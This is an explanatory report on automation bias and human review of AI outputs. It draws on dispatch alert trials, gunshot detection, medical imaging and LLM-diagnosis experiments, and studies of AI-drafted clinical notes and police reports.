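An alert from the Copenhagen software multiplies the odds of a cardiac arrest by 0.85 / 0.026, or about 33. A dispatcher who put the chance of an arrest at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) before the alert should raise it to about 78%, while one who put it at 1% should raise it only to about 25%. Two equally careful dispatchers can therefore be justified in responding differently to the same alert.

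This formula works only if the software's mistakes are independent of the dispatcher's, and they aren't, because both rely on the same caller's words. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) cites a later analysis of the Copenhagen software's errors. The software often missed arrests when the caller described the symptoms misleadingly, reported normal breathing or had trouble with the language, all of which could also mislead a dispatcher. A dispatcher who has already taken the caller's words into account should therefore multiply by much less than 33. The 3.4% figure shows how weak the remaining evidence can be when the dispatcher disagrees with the alert.

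Alert overload probably doesn't explain the Copenhagen result, because dispatchers across the whole centre saw only about five alerts a day, of which about one was right. With so few alerts, each dispatcher had little chance to learn when they were useful. Someone who sees an alert every few shifts may remember three false ones and never have seen one that caught an emergency they would have missed.

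The Copenhagen trial used one alert threshold throughout, so it doesn't show whether dispatchers would have acted on more of the true alerts if there had been fewer false ones. To test that, researchers would need to show operators the same true alerts mixed with different numbers of false ones.

The transcript correction experiment described earlier comes closer to such a test. When the editor underlined many more words, most of them transcribed correctly, the underlines seemed to direct people to errors less effectively. But correcting captions is very different from handling emergencies, and a dispatcher has much stronger reasons to look at a warning.

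### Grading alerts as possible or likely

Showing dispatchers how likely each alert is to be right can limit the damage from false ones. The software already calculates a probability, so it needs only a second threshold. Of the 5,310 Copenhagen alerts, 18% were right. Suppose 1,000 of them had scored high enough to count as "likely", and 600 of those (60%) were right. The other 4,310 would count as "possible", and 344 of them (8%) would be right. Instead of treating every alert the same way, the dispatcher could send an ambulance at once for a likely arrest and ask one more question about a possible one.

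Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested graded advice at two Swedish dispatch centres between 2021 and 2024. Their software was for situations where several patients with fairly low priority are waiting and only one ambulance is free. The ambulance dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button, and the software marked the one with the highest risk, based on the answers and notes that nurses had entered during the calls. It did not use the audio.

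The mark was red if the software's confidence was high and orange if it was low, and each was meant to cover about half of the cases. In the control group, the software calculated the risks but didn't show them. Spangler and colleagues checked whether the ambulance had gone to the patient who turned out to have the worst vital signs, such as pulse and breathing rate, and counted ties as correct.

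This happened in 68.3% of 660 cases with the advice and 62.5% of 585 without it (p = 0.047). Choosing at random would have given 55.7%. Unlike in Copenhagen, the advice clearly affected what dispatchers did. They chose the patient with the highest calculated risk in 80.9% of cases when they saw the advice and in 54.0% when they didn't.

The colours made almost no difference to how often dispatchers followed the advice. They followed the red advice in 81.7% of cases and the orange advice in 80.3%. Yet the red advice was right 78.5% of the time and the orange advice only 67.4%, so the colours contained information about accuracy that the dispatchers didn't use.

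It isn't obvious that dispatchers should have used the confidence grades. They would have chosen correctly in an estimated 72.2% of cases if they had followed all the advice, and in 71.8% if they had followed only the red advice and kept to their actual decisions in the orange cases. Even the low-confidence orange advice was apparently good enough to follow. Grades should be more useful when weak and strong alerts call for different responses, as they would if 60% of alerts graded "likely arrest" were real but only 8% of those graded "possible arrest" were. Spangler and colleagues' trial didn't test that situation.

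The two tasks also differ in ways that may explain why the Swedish dispatchers were so much more willing to accept advice. They asked for it by pressing a button when they had to choose. Every case had a patient who should go first, so the software never interrupted them about an emergency that didn't exist. Following bad advice made the wrong patient wait longer, but it didn't use an extra ambulance.

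Spangler and colleagues found no clear change in how often dispatchers followed the advice over nearly four years. They estimated that the odds fell by 2% a month (p = 0.07), which could easily be chance but, if real, would add up to a drop of about a fifth in a year. They also found no sign that dispatchers who used the software got better at choosing without it. Such learning may have made the comparison in Copenhagen less clear.

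The main result is fragile. Spangler and colleagues stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. They estimated missing vital signs statistically, and they warn that changing the random numbers used for this can change whether the result is significant. More cases were in the group with advice than in the control group, perhaps because some dispatchers repeated the request when the software didn't show them advice. If so, those dispatchers wanted the advice, but their repeated requests undermined the randomisation. Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising some concerns.

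### Use in emergency centres since the trials

These are the only two randomised trials among the 18 studies that Lee and colleagues found in a search of medical and computing databases up to August 2026. Their search excluded preprints and conference papers, so it may have missed some newer work. Eleven of the other studies developed software on past data, but none of them tested it on independent data or checked its calibration. A centre that bought such software and kept the developer's threshold could not reliably predict how many false alerts its staff would see.

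Researchers are now trying the same approach on other emergencies. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a Norwegian model for recognising strokes. The evaluation used past calls, so it can't show how dispatchers would respond to the alerts.

Some centres already use AI on live calls. Seattle's fire department used it to analyse medical emergency calls for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). A later EMS1 article, *Tech officer* (2026), reports that a 2019 memo warned that accents, disabilities and race could bias such software. The department had not addressed the warning when it began using the software on live calls in 2023. Experts want it to stop using the software until it has completed a public evaluation.

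An evaluation would have to report results separately for different groups of callers, because overall recall can hide large differences. Suppose software recognises 90% of cardiac arrests when callers speak with a familiar accent and 65% when they don't. If a fifth of the arrests are in the second group, overall recall is 85%, the same as in Copenhagen.

### Gunshot alerts that a person screens first

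In the systems described so far, the person who gets the alert also has to handle the emergency. Acoustic gunshot detection can give these jobs to different people. Microphones around a neighbourhood pick up a loud bang, and software estimates where it came from and whether it was a gunshot. A reviewer then listens to the recording and decides whether to send the alert to the police.

Unlike a dispatcher, this reviewer has no caller to look after and can check the software's classification against the sound itself. However, they hear only the sounds that the software passes on, so they can remove false alerts but can't recover gunshots that the software missed. The priming described earlier may also affect them, because a person who expects a gunshot may be more likely to mistake a firework for one.

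The precision of gunshot alerts is harder to measure than that of cardiac arrest alerts, for which a register shows which patients had an arrest. Police at the scene may find cartridge cases, a victim or a witness. If they find nothing, the sound could have been a firework, or a gunshot that left no trace they could find.

Suppose the reviewer passes on 100 alerts, and police find evidence of a shooting at 15 of the locations. An auditor could accurately report that 15% of the alerts led to evidence of a shooting. If police also tell the vendor about three alerts they know were wrong, and the vendor counts all the others as correct, it can claim an accuracy of 97%. The two figures differ because nobody knows whether the remaining 82 alerts were correct, and the true precision could be anywhere from 15% to 97%.

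The auditor's figure is still useful for deciding whether the system is worth its cost, because officers have to visit all 100 locations, but it doesn't measure how well the reviewer distinguishes gunshots from other sounds. To test that, someone could fire guns and set off fireworks at known times and places, then compare what the software flagged with what the reviewer forwarded. This would also reveal how many gunshots the software missed, which officers can't learn by visiting the locations of alerts.

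## What controlled experiments show about over-trust

To tell whether people trust a machine too much, experimenters need to know when it is wrong. They therefore add deliberate mistakes, called seeded errors, to the material and test whether people notice them. They can then compare how well people do the same task with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice.

### Why agreement isn't enough

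A person who agrees with a wrong machine may have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes a randomised study in which an AI listened to simulated consultations and suggested diagnoses while the doctor was asking questions. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who never saw it.

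If the doctors with the AI had made the mistake as often as their colleagues without it, about 21 of their 29 mistakes would have happened anyway. The remaining difference of about eight could be due to chance. Without this comparison, someone might blame the AI for all 29.

Asking people how much they trust a machine doesn't reliably show whether they will follow it either. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in correct ones, yet they accepted half of the wrong ones. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message and virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards,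 they said that this message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

People can also misremember what they checked. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) asked airline pilots to explain decisions they had made in a simulator, the pilots tended to "remember" expected warning signs that had not appeared. A reviewer may therefore sincerely report checking something they never looked at.

Comparing all three conditions avoids these problems. Let G be the gain in accuracy from correct advice and H the loss from wrong advice, both compared with no advice. If a share f of the advice is wrong, overall accuracy changes by

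(1 − f) × G − f × H

AI feedback raises accuracy overall as long as the share of cases the AI gets wrong is below G / (G + H), where G is the gain in people's accuracy when the AI is right and H is the loss when it is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people interpreted medical images, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, so the AI would have had to be wrong more than about 74% of the time (13.4 / 18.2) to lower their accuracy overall. For students, who gained 13.0 points from correct feedback and lost 9.6 from wrong feedback, the threshold was about 58%. These calculations assume that people would respond in the same way to a much worse tool.

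People are probably harder to mislead when they answer before seeing advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), participants followed advice less when they saw it only after giving a different answer. They kept 84% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, but also kept 41% of their wrong answers when the advice was correct. Experiments in which people answer first may therefore underestimate over-trust in software that shows its draft or alert from the start.

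### A flight simulator with an unreliable aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid on the same events. According to Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, eighty students flew a simple simulator, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

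Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and the map were always right. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six. The table shows the average number of events students handled correctly.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
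|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88 events) | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Aid silent (6 events) | 3.6 (59%) | 5.8 (97%) |
| Aid wrong (6 events) | 2.1 (35%) | about 6 (100%) |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid answered 97% of the events that the aid would have failed to announce, while students with the aid answered only 59%. These were omission errors in the strict sense, because people who had no aid noticed nearly all of the same events. (The discussion in Skitka's report gives 65% instead of 59%, but its own averages give 59%, and Aviation Today likewise reports that students with the aid missed 41%.)

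The students also followed 65% of the wrong directives, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student resisted all six, and 23% followed every one. Yet the students underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average, they estimated that 82% of its directives were correct, when the real figure was 94%.

Students with the aid were more accurate than those without it over all 100 events, but less accurate on the 12 events where the aid failed. According to the abstract of the published paper, participants without the aid outperformed those who had it, but this is true only of those 12 events. Correct advice raised accuracy by about 13 points, and failures lowered it by an average of about 51. An aid with these effects would therefore break even on overall accuracy at a failure rate of about 20%, compared with this aid's rate of 12%.

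In the medical imaging study, the break-even point was 74%. One reason for the difference may be that the simulator's events were easy to notice without help, so good advice could improve the students' performance only a little, while bad advice could lower it a lot. The students also hadn't committed to an answer before the aid gave its directive.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Professionals can be misled in their own field too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each image, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

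| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. All three groups also rejected some correct suggestions, giving a wrong rating about one time in five when the suggested rating was right.

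These figures are not estimates of what happens in clinics. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient depended on the ratings. The radiologists also had good reason to trust the tool, because its first ten suggestions were correct.

The experiment had no condition without suggestions, as the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging notes. The gap of about 60 points for the least experienced radiologists therefore combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. For example, if these radiologists would have rated half of the images correctly on their own, the benefit and the harm would each account for about 30 points.

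In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median recall was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers tested few readers and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result resembles what happened when the aid in the flight simulator was silent.

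Some of this over-trust may be deference to advice in general. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. If a junior colleague wrote the drafts instead of software, reviewers might trust the colleague too much as well.

### Doctors using language models

Newer trials use the language models that doctors can consult at work. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a model's suggestions. The researchers randomly assigned some physicians to receive suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the cases. This group reasoned less accurately than the others, even though all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

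In this trial, training and a free choice about using the model didn't prevent the harm. That doesn't show that training is useless, because the trial included no untrained physicians. The comparison group received error-free advice, so the difference between the groups doesn't measure the harm relative to working alone.

Doctors can also get too little from a good model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have ignored correct suggestions, as the Copenhagen dispatchers seem to have done, or asked the model the wrong questions, but nobody tested these explanations.

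No meta-analysis seems to have pooled the effect of wrong advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a scoping review, found 13 studies that reported results separately for correct and incorrect AI advice. Incorrect advice often reduced diagnostic performance, but it also tended to lower people's confidence in their decisions, and they agreed with it less often than with correct advice.

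A pooled figure might not be very useful, because the effects differ so much. In the mammography experiment, readers were 37 to 60 percentage points more accurate when the advice was correct than when it was wrong, depending on their experience.

 

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5% of the time with correct advice and 40.0% with wrong advice, a gap of 22.5 points. The gap in the medical imaging study was about 18 points.

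### What makes people harder to mislead

In the mammography experiment, experience helped radiologists avoid bad advice. The most experienced made just as good use of correct suggestions as the others, which suggests they weren't simply ignoring all advice, although the trade magazine Medical Economics reports that distrust of algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), more training was also strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09), but only 20 residents took part.

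Experience does not reliably protect people from over-trust, though. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. People who work for years with a system that rarely fails may come to think they don't need to watch it.

Training seems to work better when it describes the mistakes people make. Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students in the flight simulator. Telling students that they must verify every directive made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Students who learned about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events as the others.

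Adding a second person didn't help either. The co-pilots were supposed to watch for events but also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so the result may not apply to a colleague whose only job is to check.

General warnings had little immediate effect in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), where participants classified patterns of dark and light cells. On patterns where the AI gave wrong advice, people made errors 35% of the time without a warning and 32% with one, compared with 4% when they had no AI. In a later phase, the error rates on these patterns were 24%, 15% and 6% respectively, so the warning may have done more to stop people from adopting the AI's mistake than to prevent immediate errors.

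Dratsch suggests in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* that people should feel accountable for their decisions. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place, and an employer can require a signature more easily than it can create that feeling.

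Dratsch also suggests showing the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reasons. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested similar ideas on 131 students, who chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. Software recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. Some students also saw whether the software was "highly confident" (90% right) or "somewhat confident" (60% right).

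Those students rejected more of the low-confidence advice, both when it was wrong and when it was right, and they took longer to decide. Overall, students with confidence information did no better than students without it.

This is partly because even the low-confidence advice was right more often than not, so a student who couldn't tell which vehicle was better should have accepted it. The rating could help only if it led students to look harder and find the mistake. In an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which the same paper discusses, confidence information made pilots less prone to over-trust. But the low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could improve just by rejecting it.

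Explanations had a clearer effect in the 2024 experiment, though not on over-trust. When a display showed how the software had reached its recommendation, students accepted more of the correct advice and decided faster. They didn't reject more of the wrong advice, even though its mistakes appeared in the display as a missing symbol or a wrong number.

Ratings from other models have had better results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three different language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

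The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. The traffic light may work less well on natural errors, because several models can make the same mistake.

The evidence on workload is thinner. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that graded alarms helped in earlier experiments where people had a second task, perhaps because they had less time to verify the advice and relied more on the grade. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. That is a different problem from being busy, because more time won't help a reviewer who has no recording to check the transcript against.

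### When relying on the machine is reasonable

Following a machine that is usually right can be sensible, even though it sometimes leads to a mistake. The earlier formula for highlighting doubtful words assumed that a check always catches the error. Without that assumption, a check is worth making when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of checking

Suppose one in 50 transcripts contains a serious error that costs £500 to put right later. A clerk's check takes five minutes, costs £2.50 and catches the error 60% of the time. On average, each check saves 0.02 × 0.6 × £500 = £6, which is more than it costs. If a better recogniser makes such errors in only one transcript in 200, the average saving falls to £1.50 and no longer covers the cost of the check.

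The chance of catching the error matters just as much. If the clerk tends to hear whatever is written in the transcript and catches only 20% of errors, then at the original error rate checking saves £2, which is also less than it costs. Making the check more effective could then be better than requiring more checks.

The experiments give this argument some support. In the mammography test, 28 of 40 suggestions were correct, so a radiologist who copied all of them would have scored 70%. Weighting the published averages in the same proportion gives about 62% for the least experienced radiologists and 71% for the most experienced. The least experienced would therefore have done better by copying every suggestion.

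An accurate tool can also improve results despite over-trust. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 105,000 women. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and the AI reduced their reading workload by 44%.

The students who followed wrong directives in the flight simulator are harder to defend, since they could have checked a gauge on the same screen. But checking it took attention away from the joystick task, and only about one directive in 16 was wrong. The experiment didn't define how serious either kind of failure was, so it can't show how much checking would have been reasonable.

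### When someone else bears the loss

The calculation changes if the reviewer bears only a small part of the loss. Suppose an error in the clerk's transcript still costs £500, but only £20 of that falls on the clerk, perhaps as an awkward conversation with a manager. A check that takes £2.50 worth of effort then saves the clerk an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × £20 = £0.24. Skipping it is reasonable for the clerk, but costs a net average of £3.50 per transcript overall.

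In the call about the brother, the operator saves a few seconds by accepting the alert, and the brother faces two officers who expect a violent man. He has no say in how carefully the operator checks. The employer influences this by deciding how many calls each operator handles, but it also benefits from the time saved. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) accordingly treats over-reliance as something that organisations do as well as individuals.

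Legal liability can make reviewers bear some of the loss from a mistake, but it doesn't always encourage them to check. Sánchez explains that a clinician may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a correct one. A reviewer who worries mainly about blame may choose whichever decision is easier to defend.

Reviewers who skip checks may also get worse at catching errors. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. Before their centres introduced AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so other changes could explain the drop.

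An average error rate can hide the cases where checking matters most. Suppose the better recogniser makes serious errors in one transcript in 200 overall, but in 6% of transcripts of speakers with an unfamiliar accent. Checking a transcript saves £1.50 on average, but £18 for one of these speakers. A clerk who relies on the average will skip the checks that those speakers need.

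## Signing off clinical notes and police reports drafted by machine

Some hospitals and police forces give the reviewer a complete draft instead of a transcript. A reviewer who doubts a line in a transcript can play the matching few seconds of the recording. The lines of a draft can't be matched to the recording this way, because a language model has selected, reordered and reworded what people said.

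### Errors that read well

In the call about the brother, the recogniser produced "my brother he is outside shouting and he has made threats tonight". A language model might rewrite this as "The caller stated that her brother was outside shouting and had made threats that evening." The rewrite removes the stray "he", which was the only visible hint of a bad transcription, but keeps the false threat in a sentence that reads as if a person had written it carefully.

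Rewording the transcript also breaks the link between the draft and the confidence scores. The recogniser gave "threats" a score of 0.84, but it did not score the phrase "had made threats that evening". To mark that phrase as doubtful, the software would have to track which part of the transcript each part of the draft came from.

Draft One, a product that writes police reports from body-camera audio, made almost the same mistake in an Australian test. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) cites an October 2026 report on the product by Australia's ABC News. The draft stated that someone with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats against (a woman's) life". The officer who reviewed the footage said the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that".

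The recogniser may have dropped the "no", or the language model may have reversed the meaning of a correct transcript. The officer, who had the footage for comparison, caught the error while testing the tool on a past case. Someone with only the draft would have had no reason to doubt it. One case can't show how often this happens.

Other mistakes come from sounds unrelated to the incident. In Heber City, Utah, a police report drafted by software suggested that an officer had turned into a frog. A police sergeant explained that the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background (HR Grapevine, 2026). The recogniser may have transcribed the film accurately. An officer reviewing the draft would probably catch this error, but could miss a plausible sentence picked up from a crime drama.

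Omissions are harder still to see. A note that doesn't mention an allergy looks the same whether the patient said nothing about one, the recogniser missed it, or the language model left it out. Police reports drafted from audio also lack anything an officer saw but nobody mentioned. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which officers learned to make up for this by saying their observations aloud while the camera was recording.

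Draft One, which is made by Axon, also puts prompts in the text where the officer is expected to add information. Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* includes a sample draft about a speeding driver, with a prompt for the officer to insert how they measured the speed. Such prompts help with details that most reports of that kind need, but are less likely to help with an unusual detail, such as a witness's mention of a second car.

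### How many errors drafted notes contain

O'Kane and colleagues report error rates for notes that language models drafted from consultations. The models invented something in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes and left out relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. If uncorrected, 44% of the invented sentences could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

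The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a transcript has many more sentences than a note. Suppose a consultation has 150 spoken sentences and the note has 30:

inventions per note = 30 × 0.0147 = 0.44, of which 0.19 are serious

omissions per note = 150 × 0.0345 = 5.2, of which 0.86 are serious

An invention is more likely to be serious than an omission, but in this example serious omissions outnumber serious inventions by more than four to one. A doctor who checks the note for false statements would therefore be looking for the rarer kind of serious error. The result depends on the length of the consultation, the length of the note and the product. When different products drafted notes from the same consultation, only 35.8% of the statements were consistent.

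It isn't clear whether doctors leave out more than the software does. O'Kane and colleagues report that, in a direct comparison, AI omitted less than clinicians but added more irrelevant or invented material. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026), however, cites a blinded comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries in which the language model's summaries had more errors than the doctors', mostly omissions. The tasks may explain the difference, since a discharge summary has to condense a whole hospital stay.

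In some settings, notes written by people leave out a lot. One study cited by O'Kane and colleagues found that nurses did not record 50.5% of the patient problems they had discussed aloud. A draft that recorded 90% of them would be a large improvement, even if the nurse signed it without noticing that the other 10% were missing.

The transcription step adds errors of its own. One recogniser turned an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into a minimum of ten minutes. Other recognisers often missed or misheard short answers such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh". If a doctor asks about chest pain and the recogniser drops the patient's "uh-uh", the language model receives the question without the answer, and might leave chest pain out of the note or write that the patient has it.

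According to O'Kane and colleagues, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes generated by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If these are shares of notes, about one note in 13 still had a significant error after review. Reviewers may miss more errors in a language model's polished sentences, because wrong words in a plain transcript often look wrong.

Reviewing also takes time. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, which would come to an hour and a half a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. In several hospitals, notes became longer after the hospitals adopted the software, while clinicians typed a smaller share of the text, so they had more to read that they hadn't written.

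Ratings of a note's overall quality don't show whether this reading works. O'Kane and colleagues found that drafts scored higher for organisation and readability than for accuracy, and that average scores did not consistently match clinical safety. In the comparison of discharge summaries, reviewers judged the two kinds equally good overall but thought the language model's errors were potentially more harmful.

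### What clinicians say they check

Stoiacovici and colleagues surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Of these, 56 used a language model for clinical documents at least once a week. Most of them used ChatGPT, mainly for referral letters, discharge letters and discharge summaries. They were using general chatbots, so the survey doesn't cover software that listens to consultations.

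On average, these regular users said they checked 70.3% of the outputs line by line before putting them in the record. At that rate, a user would give about three in ten drafts a lighter check or none. Users may have chosen these drafts sensibly, for example by reading every discharge summary closely and skimming simpler documents. The survey can't distinguish this from carelessness, and it doesn't show that anyone filed a draft unchanged.

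Among regular users, 64.3% had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. The share who had received such an error is probably higher, because people who don't read a draft closely are likely to miss its errors.

The same problem affects another result. Users who had found a serious error said they checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for those who hadn't. Finding an error may make people more careful, but people who check more drafts will also find more errors, and the survey measured both at the same time.

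Users who trusted the software more tended to check less, with a rank correlation of −0.31. Trust may lead people to skip checks, or people who skip checks may see few errors and come to trust the software. Average trust among regular users was only 44 on a scale from 0 to 100, so unquestioning trust doesn't explain most of the unchecked drafts. Many of the users who didn't check may have been short of time.

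All these figures are self-reported. The analysis covered only 40% of the invited staff, and those who check carefully may have been more willing to answer. Respondents may also misremember what they checked, like the pilots who recalled warning signs that had never appeared.

Even an accurate figure for how often people check drafts wouldn't show how many errors they catch. Measuring that would require planting errors in the drafts or comparing the final note with the recording. A doctor who reads every line of a fluent note without going back to the consultation may count as a perfect checker in a survey and still miss everything the draft left out.

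### The Draft One time trial

Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 85 police officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to write reports as usual (43 officers) or with Draft One (42 officers). Together they submitted 755 reports. Before the trial, officers in the AI group watched a 17-minute training video and were repeatedly told during training that they had to review the drafts thoroughly.

The trial measured only the time between an officer opening a report and submitting it to a supervisor. In the planned analysis, reports took about 30 minutes less with Draft One, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table also shows three analyses that Adams and colleagues added after looking at the data. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

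| Reports included | Control average | Difference with Draft One | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 min | −30 min | −107 to +48 |
| Without the longest 5% | 47 min | +3 min | −4 to +10 |
| Under four hours | 51 min | +2 min | −6 to +10 |
| Under one hour | 30 min | +0.4 min | −3 to +4 |

The planned analysis, in the top row, is so imprecise that it is compatible with almost any effect, including a very large time saving. Adams and colleagues call the trial well powered, but they had expected report times to have a standard deviation of about 47 minutes, and it was over 500. A few reports had stayed open for a very long time, perhaps while the officer dealt with other calls.

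The other rows are more informative, but they select reports by how long they took, which is risky because time is what the trial measures. Another analysis avoids this by keeping every report and using the logarithm of the time to reduce the influence of extreme values. The estimated effect is 2% less time, with a range from about 20% less to 20% more. Axon had quoted an officer who reported an 82% reduction. Given the trial's results, a saving that large is very unlikely for whole reports, but a saving of 10% is still possible.

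It also doesn't show how officers spent their time. Besides writing the narrative, officers have to enter details of every person and piece of evidence in a police report. Draft One may have saved too little time on the narrative to show up in the total, or officers may have used the time saved to check the draft. EFF, a US digital rights group, reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped the product after a three-month trial. Their deputy chief said that reviewing the drafts had cut into the time saved by generating them.

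Officers in the Manchester trial had a more positive impression. *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 48% of those who had used Draft One said in a survey afterwards that it saved them time. Some may have been right, since an average change of zero can include officers who got faster and others who got slower. But editing a draft may also feel quicker than writing from scratch when it isn't. The Romanian clinicians' estimate that they saved 26 minutes a day needs the same caution, because nobody timed them.

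### Supervisors who didn't know which reports used AI

Boehme and colleagues also found that supervisors in Manchester thought Draft One had made reports better and more complete. A 2026 experiment led by Adams tested this with 92 police supervisors who didn't know how officers had written the reports. The supervisors had an average of 21.8 years' experience of approving reports, and they gave 354 evaluations of 80 reports from a randomised trial. According to the ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation, officers had written 20 of the reports with Draft One.

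The supervisors were no better than chance at telling which reports were AI-assisted (AUC 0.50). A supervisor who wants to check those reports more carefully therefore needs someone to identify them.

The two kinds of report did not differ significantly in overall quality scores, but supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). Adams told the ACLU that the difference would move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. He considers the accuracy result the most important one, because prosecutors and juries rely on reports to establish what happened.

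The statistical evidence is weaker than this makes it sound. Accuracy was one of six measures. If Draft One had no effect on any of them and the measures were independent, the chance that at least one would reach p = 0.038 would be

1 − (1 − 0.038)⁶ = 0.21

or about one in five. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by six, giving 0.23, which is nowhere near significant. That correction is too strict here, because a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several measures at once. Still, the result would be much stronger if accuracy had been the only measure.

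A second argument in the experiment's favour is that Draft One reports scored lower on all six measures. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all six pointing the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. But this calculation also assumes that the measures are independent. If supervisors' general impressions of a report influence all six scores, six low scores are closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

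There were also only 20 AI-assisted reports. Each report in the experiment received an average of four to five evaluations, which limits the influence of any one supervisor but doesn't make up for the small number of reports. Three or four poor reports could have noticeably lowered the average. The result is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more reports, but it isn't firm evidence that Draft One makes reports less accurate.

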